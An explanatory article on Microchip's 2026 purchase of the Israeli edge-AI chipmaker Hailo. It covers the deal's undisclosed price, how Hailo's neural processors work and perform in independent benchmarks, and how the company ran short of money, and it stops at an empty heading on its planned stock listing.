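# Microchip's acquisition of the Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo

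## The sale and its terms

On July 24, 2026, Microchip Technology, a US chipmaker based in Chandler, Arizona, agreed to buy Hailo, an Israeli company whose chips run artificial intelligence inside cameras, robots and other devices. The deal closed on September 21. Investors had put roughly $340 million into Hailo since 2017 and had at one point valued it at more than $1 billion. Microchip did not publish the price, but Israeli newspapers reported that it was small, perhaps only tens of millions of dollars.

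Four veterans of an Israeli military technology unit, Orr Danon, Avi Baum, Hadar Zeitlin and Rami Feig, founded Hailo in Tel Aviv. Hailo raised $344 million, according to the chip-industry analyst Jon Peddie (2026) in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo*; other figures range from about $340 million to just over $350 million. Hailo sold mainly to makers of industrial and automotive equipment, and its first publicly named customer was HP, which offers Hailo cards for checkout systems. By the summer of 2026 Hailo was short of cash and, after layoffs, had about 110 employees.

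Microchip is far larger and less specialized than Hailo. It is best known for microcontrollers, small computers on a single chip that run one device, such as a thermostat or a motor. It also sells FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture) and parts for power, timing and networking. Microchip (2026) reported net sales of $1.485 billion for the quarter that ended in June, up 38% from a year earlier. It has bought about a dozen companies in 20 years, by Peddie's count, and Hailo was the first since Steve Sanghi returned as chief executive in 2025.

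### AI inside a security camera

Hailo's chips are for devices like a security camera over a warehouse door that has to raise an alarm when a person appears at night. The camera could send all its video to a data center, where servers run a neural network, a program trained on many labeled pictures to recognize people. But at 4 megabits per second, an ordinary rate for high-definition video, it would send about 43 gigabytes a day, nearly all of it showing an empty yard, and the alarm would fail whenever the connection did.

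The other way is edge AI, which runs the model on the device that gathers the data. In a camera, for example, the sensor captures a frame, and a processing stage corrects its color and noise. The neural network then turns the pixels into a short list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a score for how likely the label is. Ordinary software reads the list and decides whether to send an alert, which may be a few hundred bytes long. The video can stay in the camera. CTech's *Microchip acquires Hailo after Israeli AI chip startup's dramatic fall* repeats the usual arguments that edge AI responds faster and uses less bandwidth and power.

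Engineers train the network beforehand, normally in a data center. The camera only does inference, using the trained network to produce an answer. Inference on a single frame can take billions of multiplications and additions, and a general-purpose processor small enough for a camera does them too slowly or runs too hot. The camera therefore needs a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit that does this arithmetic and little else.

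A camera maker could buy Hailo's NPUs in two forms. The Hailo-8 and Hailo-10 families are AI accelerators, separate chips that do only the neural-network arithmetic while a host processor runs everything else. The Hailo-15 is a system on chip (SoC) for cameras, which combines the general processor, the video encoder and the NPU on one piece of silicon.

Hailo was fabless, meaning it designed chips and paid other companies to manufacture them. This spared it the cost of a factory but left it exposed to manufacturers' prices.

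The figure of more than $1 billion was a valuation, which is the value of a whole company implied by the price investors pay for new shares. If a fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a company, the valuation is $1 billion, even though nobody has offered to buy the rest. A sale price, by contrast, is what one buyer pays for the whole company.

### What Microchip disclosed

Microchip (2026) announced on July 24 that it expected to close the deal toward the end of September, subject to regulatory approvals and the usual conditions. It would not disclose the terms, and it did not expect the purchase to materially affect its financial results. Most of the announcement describes what Microchip was getting: the three chip families, their software, more than 100 current customers and more than 10,000 developers. Many of the developers use Hailo parts with the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer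 popular with hobbyists.

Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026) attributes the customer count to Microchip, but itself describes Hailo as having "dozens of customers", most of them in East Asia and especially China. Neither number shows how much any customer was buying.

The sale closed roughly on schedule. Microchip announced the closing on September 21, according to Insider Monkey's *Microchip (MCHP) Closes its Hailo Deal*. Peddie noted three days later that neither company had disclosed the terms.

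Microchip did not disclose the price, which is weak evidence that it was low, because Microchip often withholds the terms of small purchases. Microchip (2024) withheld them when it bought VSI, a South Korean maker of in-car networking chips. It did so again in October 2026 when it bought VORAGO, which makes radiation-hardened microcontrollers (dpa-AFX, *Microchip Technology Acquires VORAGO Technologies For Undisclosed Sum*, 2026). Both purchases fit Microchip's current preference for "smaller tuck-in acquisitions", stated in *Strengthening Our Portfolio*, its public list of acquisitions.

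### The reported price

The only price figure comes from Globes, an Israeli business daily. On July 15, nine days before the agreement, its article *US chipmaker in advanced talks to buy Hailo* cited unnamed sources who put the deal at "just tens of millions of dollars" and expected Hailo's shareholders to write off their investment. Globes did not name the buyer, but it described a US chipmaker listed on Nasdaq and expected a signature within two weeks. Both details were right, which is some reason to trust the sources on the price as well.

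The figure of tens of millions of dollars comes from reports of the talks, not from a signed contract. When Globes reported the agreement on July 26, it described the price only as "a small amount". CTech, the English edition of the financial daily Calcalist, cited industry estimates that the price was a fraction of Hailo's earlier valuations. That could mean tens of millions, but it could also mean $200 million, since Hailo's valuation had already dropped below $500 million when its attempt to go public failed.

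One piece of evidence comes from a named party, Delek Automotive, an Israeli car importer that was among Hailo's largest shareholders and had also provided emergency financing. According to CTech, Delek had announced that it would write off most of its investment in its next accounts. Delek would be unlikely to do that if it expected the sale to return most of the roughly $340 million that investors had put in. The price can't be worked out from the write-off, because what Delek gets back also depends on Hailo's debts and on the order in which lenders and shareholders are paid.

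If Globes is right, the price was between about $20 million and $100 million. That is at most a tenth of a $1 billion valuation, and between 6% and 29% of the money Hailo had raised.

### What "not material" means

Microchip's statement that the deal was not material does not confirm that the price was tiny. US securities law sets no dollar threshold for materiality. Roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so materiality depends on the size of the company. Microchip's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), valued the shares held by outside investors at about $34.0 billion as of September 2025. Operating income in the June quarter was $336.8 million. Net income was $202.0 million that quarter and rose to $373.6 million in the quarter in which the deal closed, according to dpa-AFX's *Microchip Technology Inc. Q2 Income Climbs* (2026).

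The statement was also about financial results, where a purchase price mostly doesn't appear. The buyer records the cash it pays as an asset on its balance sheet. Only part of that asset, such as the acquired technology, then becomes an expense, a little each quarter over several years. The table uses three assumed prices and the harshest simple assumption, that the whole price becomes an expense in equal parts over ten years.

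| Assumed price | Share of Microchip's $34.0 billion market value | Expense per quarter | Share of June-quarter operating income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 0.15% | $1.25 million | 0.4% |
| $300 million | 0.9% | $7.5 million | 2.2% |
| $1 billion | 2.9% | $25 million | 7.4% |

Microchip called the effect on its results immaterial, which would have been hard to defend if it had paid $1 billion, so a price near Hailo's peak valuation is unlikely. But it could have said the same after paying $300 million, several times what Globes reported, so the statement does little to distinguish a price of $50 million from one of $300 million.

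Globes reported that Hailo had struggled to produce significant revenue, and Microchip's results are consistent with that. One percent of Microchip's June-quarter sales is about $15 million, or $59 million a year. If Hailo had been selling several times that much, its revenue would have shown up in Microchip's growth. Hailo's costs must also be small relative to Microchip's income. If each of the 110 employees cost $250,000 a year (an assumed figure), the payroll would be about $7 million a quarter, or 2% of Microchip's operating income.

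The price therefore remains unconfirmed. A firm figure could come from Microchip's quarterly report (Form 10-Q) for July to September, which is on its *Financial Results* page. The cash-flow statement in such a report includes cash spent on acquisitions, although a company may combine a small purchase with other items. Delek's accounts could also help, since Delek has to record whatever it received.

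### Shares or business

On July 15 Globes described talks to buy Hailo's "activity", which in Israeli business reporting usually means a company's operations rather than its shares. The difference matters for a company in debt. A buyer of the shares pays the shareholders and takes over the company, including its contracts and debts. If the buyer purchases the operations instead, it chooses which assets and contracts to take and pays the company for them. The company keeps any debts the buyer leaves behind, pays its lenders and passes anything that remains to its shareholders.

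Hailo had taken emergency loans, so the reported "tens of millions of dollars" could be Microchip's full cost, with the lenders paid out of it. It could also be what Microchip paid on top of debts it took over, in which case the purchase cost more than the reported figure.

It is still unclear whether Microchip is buying Hailo as a company or buying its business. Microchip wrote that it would "acquire Hailo", and Danon, Hailo's chief executive, spoke of "joining Microchip", both of which sound like a purchase of the company. Globes wrote that employees would move to Microchip, which sounds more like a purchase of the business. Companies and newspapers use all these phrases for either kind of deal, so the wording doesn't establish the legal form.

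In mid-July the parties were still considering a smaller deal, in which Microchip would take only Hailo's intellectual property and some of its engineers. They seem to have signed a broader one. Microchip listed products, customers and the developer community among the things it was acquiring, and Hailo's chips stayed on sale after the closing. The header of Hailo's *Edge AI Goes Mass Market* (2026), a web page updated in November, has a joint Hailo and Microchip logo above a menu that still includes the Hailo-8, Hailo-10H and Hailo-15.

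### The staff and the Israeli center

Nine days before the agreement, it was unclear whether Hailo's engineers would stay together or whether its development center would stay in Israel. Globes reported that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had joined efforts to keep the company's technology and people in the country. By July 26, Globes's industry sources expected Danon to remain in charge and most of the 110 employees to move to Microchip, which would set up a second Israeli development center for them. Microchip's announcement includes no headcount or plan for a site, but it lists the retention of key employees among the deal's risks, as such announcements usually do.

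Globes traces Microchip's existing Israeli center to PowerDsine, which made power-over-Ethernet chips that send electricity to a device through its network cable. Microchip most likely acquired the center in 2018 when it bought Microsemi, a US chipmaker that had bought PowerDsine about a decade earlier. Microchip's list of acquisitions has power-over-Ethernet products arriving between 2016 and 2018 as part of a much larger purchase that also brought in its FPGAs, which matches Microsemi. Globes says PowerDsine was bought "in 2018 for $245 million", but the date looks wrong, and the price is most likely what Microsemi paid.

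## How Hailo's chips work

Hailo's founders built the company around one idea in chip design, keeping a neural network's data next to the circuits that use it. This worked very well for some networks and badly for others.

### Why moving data is the bottleneck

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a grid of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. Most networks for cameras are convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of weights across the picture. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network for classifying images, has 25.6 million weights and needs about 8 billion operations for one small picture, counting multiplications and additions separately.

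Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a tiny circuit and very little energy. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip typically takes at least a hundred times as much energy, and the wires between the two chips can carry only so many bytes a second. If a chip fetched all of ResNet-50's weights from external memory for every frame, at one byte per weight and 800 frames a second, it would have to move about 20 gigabytes a second for the weights alone. If the memory couldn't keep up, adding more multipliers wouldn't make the chip faster.

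A camera also has little power to spare. According to Hailo's white paper *A Practical Guide to Edge AI Power Efficiency*, a typical home or office security camera uses less than 4 watts in total, so even a 5-watt processor is too much for it. The white paper also quotes Vivienne Sze and colleagues, who warn that a network's operation count is a poor guide to its energy use because the count leaves out where the data is stored and how often the chip reuses each number.

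### Memory beside the compute units

A graphics processor (GPU) keeps weights and intermediate results in a large external memory and generally works through the network layer by layer, reading from that memory and writing back to it. Hailo's designers instead split the memory into many small pieces and spread them among the compute units. The founders' patent, *Neural network processor incorporating multi-level hierarchical aggregated computing and memory elements* (Baum, Danon and colleagues, 2022), describes small processing elements that each have their own multipliers and local memory. Groups of these elements form larger blocks with additional memory, and data moves from one level to the next through shared memory.

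An ordinary processor also uses energy to read its instructions from memory. In the design Hailo patented, control signals travel on a separate path from the data and don't need those memory reads. This is practical because a convolutional network performs the same operations in the same order on every frame, whatever the picture shows.

The amount of arithmetic needed relative to the number of weights varies between neural networks and between their layers, so the Hailo-8 has a configurable interconnect between its compute, memory and control blocks. Electronic Design's *Machine-Learning Chip Takes on Rugged Apps* likens this interconnect to an FPGA.

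The blocks form a pipeline. Each layer of the network occupies its own group of blocks, so while the second layer works on one frame, the first can start on the next. The weights stay in place as the frames move through the layers. The slowest layer sets the frame rate, but each frame still has to pass through every layer, so a chip like this can process many frames a second and still be slow to finish each one.

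### From trained network to chip

Hailo's Dataflow Compiler, which a developer runs before the device ships, works out which blocks each layer gets. According to Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO family of object detectors, its export tool first converts the trained network to a common file format called ONNX. Hailo's software then parses the network into layers, reduces its numbers to 8 bits and compiles the result into a file that the chip can load.

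The compiler has to divide the chip's limited multipliers and memory among the neural network's layers. A layer that does a lot of arithmetic needs many multipliers, or it will slow the whole pipeline, while a layer with many weights needs more memory. A good arrangement gives every layer enough of both and leaves little of the chip idle.

The reduction to fewer bits, called quantization, makes the packing easier. Engineers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit version divides that range into 256 levels, about 0.008 apart, and rounds each weight to the nearest one. A 4-bit version has only 16 levels, about 0.13 apart. These versions need a quarter and an eighth of the memory, respectively, but rounding makes the weights slightly wrong, and the errors can build up from layer to layer. Hailo's tools can mix the formats, with 8 bits for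 most layers, 4 bits for a few that tolerate it and 16 bits where precision matters most.

The compiler also needs a measure of how large the intermediate results get, so the developer runs sample pictures through the network. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026) warns that a poor choice of method for this step can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%.

### When a model does not fit

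The Hailo-8 has no external memory, so the weights and intermediate results have to fit on the chip. If a network is too big, the compiler cuts it into parts. The chip loads the first part, runs it, then loads the next. The pipeline stalls at each switch, and the chip has to reload the weights for each pass, which the design was supposed to avoid.

Baltieri and Peruzzi, who work at Covision Lab in Italy, measured the effect on speed. Their Hailo-8 ran ResNet-50 at 771 frames per second. On ResNet-101, which has 1.7 times as many weights and needs about twice the arithmetic, it ran at only 112 frames per second, roughly a seventh of that rate. EdgeCortix's Sakura II, a competing accelerator with external memory, slowed only from 507 to 355 frames per second.

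### The four chips

Chipmakers rate NPUs by their peak arithmetic speed, measured in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). The table lists the ratings of Hailo's four main products.

| Chip | Announced | TOPS | Power | Memory | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hailo-8 | 2019 | 26 (8-bit) | 2.5 W typical | On the chip only | Vision accelerator for industrial equipment and cars |
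| Hailo-8L | 2023 | 13 (8-bit) | 1.5 W typical | On the chip only | Smaller, cheaper vision accelerator |
| Hailo-15 | 2023 | 7 to 20, depending on version | Not comparable, since it covers the whole camera processor | External | SoC for smart cameras |
| Hailo-10H | 2024 | 40 (4-bit) or 20 (8-bit) | Under 3.5 W typical | 8 GB, external | Accelerator for language models and other large models |

The Hailo-10H is rated at 40 TOPS for 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, which most vision networks use, its rating is lower than that of the Hailo-8 from five years earlier.

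The Hailo-15 is an SoC because a camera needs most of an SoC with or without AI. Some chip has to correct the sensor's picture, compress the video and handle the network connection. A camera maker that adds a Hailo-8 pays for a second chip and the board space around it, and has to send every frame between the two chips. The Hailo-15 does all of this work on one chip. Hailo had argued in its white paper that dedicated AI processors should be more efficient than SoCs, whose general-purpose parts lower their average efficiency. That is fair if one counts only the neural network, but a camera has to power those other parts anyway.

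The Hailo-10H has its own memory because language models are far too big for the older design. A model with 1.5 billion weights takes 0.75 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. The memory on a small chip holds far less; the Sakura II, for example, has 20 megabytes. Hailo therefore added a memory controller and put 8 gigabytes of external memory on the module. This made large models possible, but running them from external memory loses the main advantage of Hailo's design.

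### What 26 TOPS means in practice

Dividing the Hailo-8's rating by the work in one pass of ResNet-50 gives the highest frame rate the chip could reach in theory:

26 trillion operations per second ÷ 8 billion operations per frame = 3,250 frames per second

The 771 frames per second that Baltieri and Peruzzi measured is 24% of that. Electronic Design reported an early figure of 682 frames per second at under 1.7 watts, or 21%. Hailo calls TOPS a theoretical limit that is "nearly impossible to reach", because it assumes every multiplier is always busy. In practice, some layers finish early and wait for the slowest one, and others are the wrong shape to fill the blocks they occupy.

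Still, 24% is a good result. The next table applies the same division to other edge chips in the same test.

| Chip | Stated TOPS | Frames per second, ResNet-50 | Share of theoretical rate | Delay per frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hailo-8 | 26 | 771 | 24% | 5.0 ms |
| Qualcomm QCS6490 | 12 | 238 | 16% | 3.3 ms |
| Qualcomm QCS8550 | 48 | 690 | 12% | 2.3 ms |
| EdgeCortix Sakura II | 60 | 507 | 7% | 1.9 ms |

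The Hailo-8 processed the most frames per second but took the longest over each one, as expected from a pipeline. At 771 frames per second and 5.0 milliseconds per frame, it must have been processing about four frames at once, while the other chips processed one or two. The delay hardly matters for a camera that takes 30 frames a second, since a new frame arrives only every 33 milliseconds. The high frame rate is useful when one chip has to serve several cameras or run several networks.

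Baltieri and Peruzzi also report 4,625 frames per second for the Hailo-8 with six streams at once. That can't be right, because it would take 37 trillion operations per second and the chip can do at most 26 trillion. It is probably a counting error, since most of the networks in that part of the test sped up by exactly 6.00 times. The single-stream results are more believable and still impressive. On MobileNetV4, a small convolutional network, the Hailo-8 reached 5,948 frames per second, against 5,299 for an Nvidia RTX A5000, a workstation GPU rated at 230 watts.

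### Speed and accuracy on camera tasks

The most careful comparison on vision tasks is *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), which tested the Hailo-8, the Hailo-10H and two competing NPUs, DeepX's DX-M1 and Mobilint's Regulus. Each chip classified images with ResNet-50, detected objects with YOLOv5m and located people's joints with YOLOv8s-pose. The researchers ran 5,000 images per task, one at a time, and repeated each run four times. They plugged both Hailo chips and the DX-M1 into the same host, an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, so the results for those three are directly comparable.

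The table shows the results when each chip ran with its maker's recommended software. The times cover everything from loading the image to the final answer. The accuracy losses are relative to the original 32-bit network, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Hailo-8 | Hailo-10H | DeepX DX-M1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification, time | 8.8 ms | 9.7 ms | 7.2 ms |
| Object detection, time | 28.1 ms | 33.7 ms | 53.8 ms |
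| Pose estimation, time | 22.2 ms | 32.7 ms | 55.1 ms |
| Object detection, accuracy lost | 6.0 points | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Pose estimation, accuracy lost | 11.1 points | 11.6 points | 0.9 points |

The Hailo chips were clearly faster on the two harder tasks, but they lost accuracy. An 11-point loss from a starting score of 59 is large, and a customer who needs reliable joint positions might well prefer the slower chip. The Regulus, which ran on its own board, lost 2.7 points.

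In a plain 8-bit conversion, without the makers' optional tuning, the DX-M1 lost about 1 point on pose estimation and the Hailo chips lost 9 to 10. 8-bit arithmetic alone therefore doesn't explain the Hailo chips' loss. Something in Hailo's conversion tools or its chips' arithmetic worked badly with this network, but Jo and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

The newer Hailo-10H was slower than the Hailo-8 on all three tasks, so it was not an upgrade for a customer with an ordinary vision product. The gap was wider when the researchers timed only the call to the NPU. The Hailo-10H took 9.5 milliseconds on ResNet-50 and 95 on YOLOv5m, while the Hailo-8 took 4.2 and 23. The Hailo-10H's lower 8-bit rating explains some of this gap, but not the fourfold difference on YOLOv5m.

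### Unsupported models and the work of conversion

Baltieri and Peruzzi tried 12 well-known image networks, and the Hailo-8 failed to run four of them: ConvNeXt-Tiny, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3-Small and Tiny-ViT-5M. The Nvidia GPU ran all 12, and the Qualcomm chips ran nearly all. Among the other dedicated accelerators, the Sakura II also failed on four and Axelera's Metis failed on six. A GPU can run a new kind of operation as soon as somebody writes the software for it, but a dedicated chip can run it only if the chip's designers built in support for a similar enough operation.

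Hailo's design suits transformers less well. These networks underlie language models and have become common in vision as well. Their central step, attention, multiplies intermediate results by one another, so it gains less from a design that holds fixed weights in place. The Hailo-8 ran one small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, at 94 frames per second, while Qualcomm's QCS6490 reached 217 with less than half the TOPS.

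Developers can often get around a failure by replacing the unsupported operations and retraining the network. This takes time and some knowledge of the chip, and a customer using a GPU would not have to make these changes.

Even a supported network needs tuning. In the test by Jo and colleagues, object detection with the plain conversion and a common software pipeline took 59 milliseconds per image on the Hailo-8 and 125 on the Hailo-10H. With Hailo's recommended settings and software, the times fell to 28 and 34. Hailo publishes detailed settings for popular networks. One tuned version of YOLOv5m for the Hailo-10H, for example, had 4-bit weights in four layers, needed an extra round of fine-tuning and had to force one layer back to 8 bits. A company with its own network would have to find equivalent settings itself or ask Hailo for help.

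The tools also arrived late for some users. When Raspberry Pi launched its AI Kit with a Hailo accelerator, buyers could run ready-made examples, but the compiler for custom networks came out only later, after experienced users had asked for it. Baltieri and Peruzzi, who tried the software of several chipmakers, found Hailo's compiler and programming interfaces notably well designed. Their main complaint was the range of networks the software could handle.

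### Why more TOPS would not speed up a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each new token, the chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory. It can't produce tokens faster than it can read the weights:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ model size

The model with 1.5 billion weights occupies 0.75 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. If the Hailo-10H's memory delivers 17 gigabytes per second, as a 32-bit connection to common LPDDR4X memory would, the chip can generate at most 17 ÷ 0.75, or about 23, tokens per second.

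The arithmetic limit is far higher. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 3 billion operations. At 20 TOPS, the chip could do enough arithmetic for about 6,700 tokens per second, so its multipliers are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the TOPS would raise the 6,700 to 13,300 and leave the 23 where it was. Only faster memory or a smaller model would help. (TOPS do matter while the chip reads the user's prompt, because it can then process many tokens for each read of the weights.)

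*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of this size, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H. Over 20 runs of the same 258-token prompt, the model generated 6.9 tokens per second, with almost no variation. At that speed a 500-token answer takes 72 seconds. An iPhone 16 Pro already slowed by heat generated 23.7 tokens per second.

The researchers attribute the low speed to memory bandwidth, but that is probably only part of the explanation. At 6.9 tokens per second, the chip reads about 5 gigabytes of weights a second, well below what such memory normally delivers. Their setup also ran some of the work on the Raspberry Pi's processor and added a delay for every token. Their power figure is not usable because they report 1.87 watts for the whole system under load but about 3.5 watts when idle.

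### The Hailo-10H against a Jetson

Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer with a GPU, is the obvious alternative for running language models on a device. Its memory delivers 102 gigabytes per second, six times the figure assumed above for the Hailo-10H.

In *Cloud to Edge* (2026), Renney, Trad and colleagues compared an Nvidia Jetson with a Raspberry Pi 5 fitted with a Hailo-10H. They asked several small models why the sky is blue, stopped each answer at 100 tokens and averaged five runs. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, the Hailo system produced 6.3 tokens per second, while the Jetson produced 9.1. The Hailo system drew about 6 watts, compared with 12 to 13 for the Jetson, and used less energy per token (0.88 joules against 1.17). It cost $452, compared with $305 for the Jetson.

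Other models did much worse on the Hailo-10H. A DeepSeek model with the same number of weights ran at 1.5 tokens per second, compared with 9.6 on the Jetson. Llama 3.2 3B, a model about twice the size, ran at 1.0 token per second, compared with 6.3 on the Jetson, and used three times as much energy per token. Memory bandwidth can't explain the DeepSeek result, because the chip had to read about as much data as it did for Qwen. Hailo had probably optimized its software for some models and not for others.

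*Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for Hailo. It tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures, on 30 prompts run three times each, and measured power at each computer's supply. The Hailo system produced 16.3 tokens per second at 6.6 watts, and the Jetson 24.9 at 13.5 watts. Energy per token was about the same, at 0.68 joules for the Hailo system and 0.72 for the Jetson, a difference small enough to be chance. The Jetson used less energy for answers shorter than about 40 tokens and more for longer ones. On a 25-question accuracy test, the Hailo system answered 15 correctly and the Jetson 16.

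It is hard to know how far to trust this, because the same researchers measured a far higher text speed on the Hailo-10H than anyone else. They acknowledge the conflict and cite other measurements from *Edge-LLM-Bench*, by Le and Durmaz Incel, and from the Japanese website ai-local-lab. The table compares the results for Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights on the Hailo-10H and on the Raspberry Pi's own processor.

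| Test | Hailo-10H, tokens per second | Raspberry Pi 5 processor, tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tummalapalli and colleagues | 6.9 | Not tested |
| Renney and colleagues | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Le and Durmaz Incel | 7.8 | 12.7 |
| ai-local-lab | 7.1 | 9.7 |
| Liao and colleagues | 22.3 | 8.1 |

Four of the five Hailo results are between 6 and 8, and Hailo's own published figures for two such models, 6.8 and 9.5, are close. The fifth result, 22.3 from Liao and colleagues, is just under the theoretical limit of 23, so they may have had better software, but nobody has explained why it is so much higher than the others. The 0.3 that Renney and colleagues measured for the Raspberry Pi's processor is also an outlier, so their claim of a 10- to 40-fold energy saving from adding the Hailo-10H looks much too high.

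The Hailo-10H probably generated text no faster than the processor of the computer it was plugged into, at least with the software most people had. Both read the model's weights from similar memory, which helps explain why. The accelerator had other benefits, though. In the test by Liao and colleagues, it left 83% of the Raspberry Pi's processor free for other work and ran for half an hour at about 54 °C, while the processor on its own heated up to around 84 °C and had to slow down.

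### Was the technology excellent?

Sources in Globes called Hailo's technology excellent. The tests largely support that view for the Hailo-8 running convolutional networks that fit on the chip, apart from the loss of accuracy on pose estimation. But Hailo's main selling point, efficiency, remains unproven, because neither of the two independent tests of the Hailo-8 measured its power consumption. Hailo claimed 403 frames per second per watt on ResNet-50, against 31 for Nvidia's Xavier AGX, but it took the numbers from published benchmarks and noted that they were not a like-for-like comparison.

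The Hailo-10H was slower than its predecessor on vision and slower than a cheaper Jetson on language. Its clearest advantage was using about half as much power as the Jetson. "Excellent" is therefore too strong for the Hailo-10H. The praise in Globes fits a chip that Hailo announced in 2019 for the kind of neural network most cameras ran then.

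## How Hailo ran out of money

Hailo's founders started the company in 2017. It announced the Hailo-8 in 2019 and began mass production in 2021. Investors had put in $88 million by then, according to Globes' *Hailo raising $100m, to become Israel's latest unicorn* (2021).

### The rounds up to 2021

Startups usually raise money in rounds, selling new shares to investors each time. Hailo began with a seed round of about $3.5 million. It raised another $12.5 million in 2018, when it expected to have samples of its chip in the first half of 2019. Evertiq's *Hailo raises $12.5M to develop chip for embedded AI applications* lists early backers including Zohar Zisapel, a well-known Israeli entrepreneur who chaired Hailo; the investment platform OurCrowd; the transport fund Maniv Mobility; and Gil Agmon, the chief executive of Delek Automotive. According to the news site NoCamels, Hailo raised another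 $60 million in March 2020 to sell the Hailo-8 worldwide.

Delek imports Mazda, Ford and BMW cars, and Hailo's early plans centered on self-driving cars. Agmon had already done well from similar investments. Delek had invested $14.7 million in Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, and later sold $158 million of its shares (Sternlicht, 2021, *The entrepreneur with an eye for autotech unicorns*). By June 2021 Delek had invested $34.5 million in Hailo and owned about 12% of it.

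Hailo's next round, announced in October 2021, raised $136 million. The Israeli investment firm Poalim Equity led it with Agmon. The venture arm of the Swiss robotics company ABB and several Israeli car importers also invested. Orbach (2021), in *New unicorn Hailo raises $136 million Series C for AI chips*, reported that Hailo had raised $224 million in total and had more than 150 employees, with plans to hire 100 more.

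Hailo did not disclose the valuation. A source close to the company told Euronews that it was $1 billion, while Calcalist had earlier reported $1.1 billion. Both figures could be right, because investors quote valuations either before new money is added ("pre-money") or after ("post-money"), and a company worth $1 billion before it receives about $100 million is worth about $1.1 billion afterward.

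The valuation depended on future growth. Industry sources told Globes in June 2021 that Hailo expected revenue of $5.5 million that year and $190 million in 2024. Investors had therefore valued Hailo at roughly 180 times its expected 2021 sales. Danon was more cautious in public, telling Calcalist that he expected significant income in 2022 but that "the big leap will come in several years".

### The last $120 million

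Hailo raised its last big round, $120 million, in April 2024 at a reported valuation of $1.2 billion. The investors included the Zisapel family, Agmon and the Israeli businessman Alfred Akirov. Schwiger (2026), in *Hailo Lays Off Half Its Workforce as It Seeks a Buyer*, dates the round to June 2024, but Jewish Business News' *Watch Out Intel Israel's Hailo Is Advancing With Chip Making* (2024) quoted Danon on its closing on April 2. Danon said the money and the new Hailo-10 would help Hailo bring generative AI to edge devices. Hailo was also preparing for a possible stock-market listing.

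Hailo's reported valuation rose from $1 billion in 2021 to $1.2 billion in 2024, but most of the increase may have been new cash. If the 2024 figure was post-money, investors valued the existing company at $1.08 billion. If the 2021 figure was pre-money, the company was worth slightly more than that, about $1.1 billion, right after the 2021 round. Under those two assumptions, Hailo's shares had gained nothing in two and a half years. The press also described the 2024 round as an extension of the 2021 one, and companies often sell shares in an extension at or near the old price.

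The $120 million and the earlier $224 million add up to $344 million, the total that CTech and Peddie report and other articles round to $340 million. Globes's figure of "more than $350 million" may include small rounds and grants, since the list in Oficina Nacional de Emprendimiento's *Hailo*, a database page from a Spanish government office for startups, adds up to about $353 million plus a €3 million grant. Globes may also have counted the emergency loans of 2026.

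The $120 million lasted less than two years. Hailo had about 300 employees at the start of 2026. If each cost $250,000 a year, the payroll would have been $75 million a year and used up the whole round in 19 months, by November 2025. This estimate is consistent with later events, but it is rough because it leaves out the cost of developing and manufacturing chips, Hailo's revenue, and any cash left from 2021.

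### Layoffs and a loan at 1.5% a month

In early January 2026 Hailo announced that it was laying off about 10% of its staff. Globes' *Hailo cuts 10% of workforce* (2026) reported about 30 layoffs out of 300 employees, and CTech's *AI chip unicorn Hailo to lay off nearly 10% of staff* put the number at slightly under 30 out of more than 300. Hailo described the cuts as a shift in focus toward robotics and "physical AI", the industry's name for AI in machines that sense and act, and away from markets that were adopting AI slowly.

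Hailo was probably already in financial trouble when it announced the layoffs. In the same month, it borrowed $9 million from Delek at 1.5% interest a month, a rate that a healthy company would be unlikely to accept. Hailo told Globes that the layoffs were unconnected to its fundraising, and CTech reported that the company did not consider itself in financial distress. Hailo also said that it expected to raise "significant capital", and CTech described a large funding round as under way, but no such round ever closed.

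The terms of the loan come from CTech's *Cash-strapped AI chip startup Hailo sees valuation halved to under $500 million*, which drew on Delek's financial statements. The rate could double to 3% a month if Hailo did not complete a "liquidity event" within a year, meaning a deal such as a sale or a stock-market listing that lets investors turn their shares into cash. If Hailo paid no interest along the way and each month's interest was added to the debt, the yearly rates would be:

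1.015¹² − 1 = 19.6%

1.03¹² − 1 = 42.6%

At the lower rate, a $9 million loan grows to about $10.8 million in a year. Without compounding, the yearly rates would be 18% and 36%. The sale to Microchip closed in September, about eight months after the loan, so Hailo probably never paid the higher rate. When the sale closed, Hailo would have owed Delek about $10.1 million.

Globes' *Hailo lays off 50% of workforce* puts the emergency borrowing higher, at $12 million from "interested parties", an Israeli legal term for major shareholders and other insiders. Both figures could be right if Delek lent $9 million and other insiders lent the remaining $3 million, but neither newspaper confirms this.

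Even $12 million would have paid Hailo's remaining 270 employees for only a little over two months, assuming $250,000 per employee a year. The lenders were most likely keeping Hailo running until it could find much more money elsewhere.

The loan also gave Delek, which was already a shareholder, a claim on the first money from any sale, ahead of investors who held only shares.

### The plan to go public

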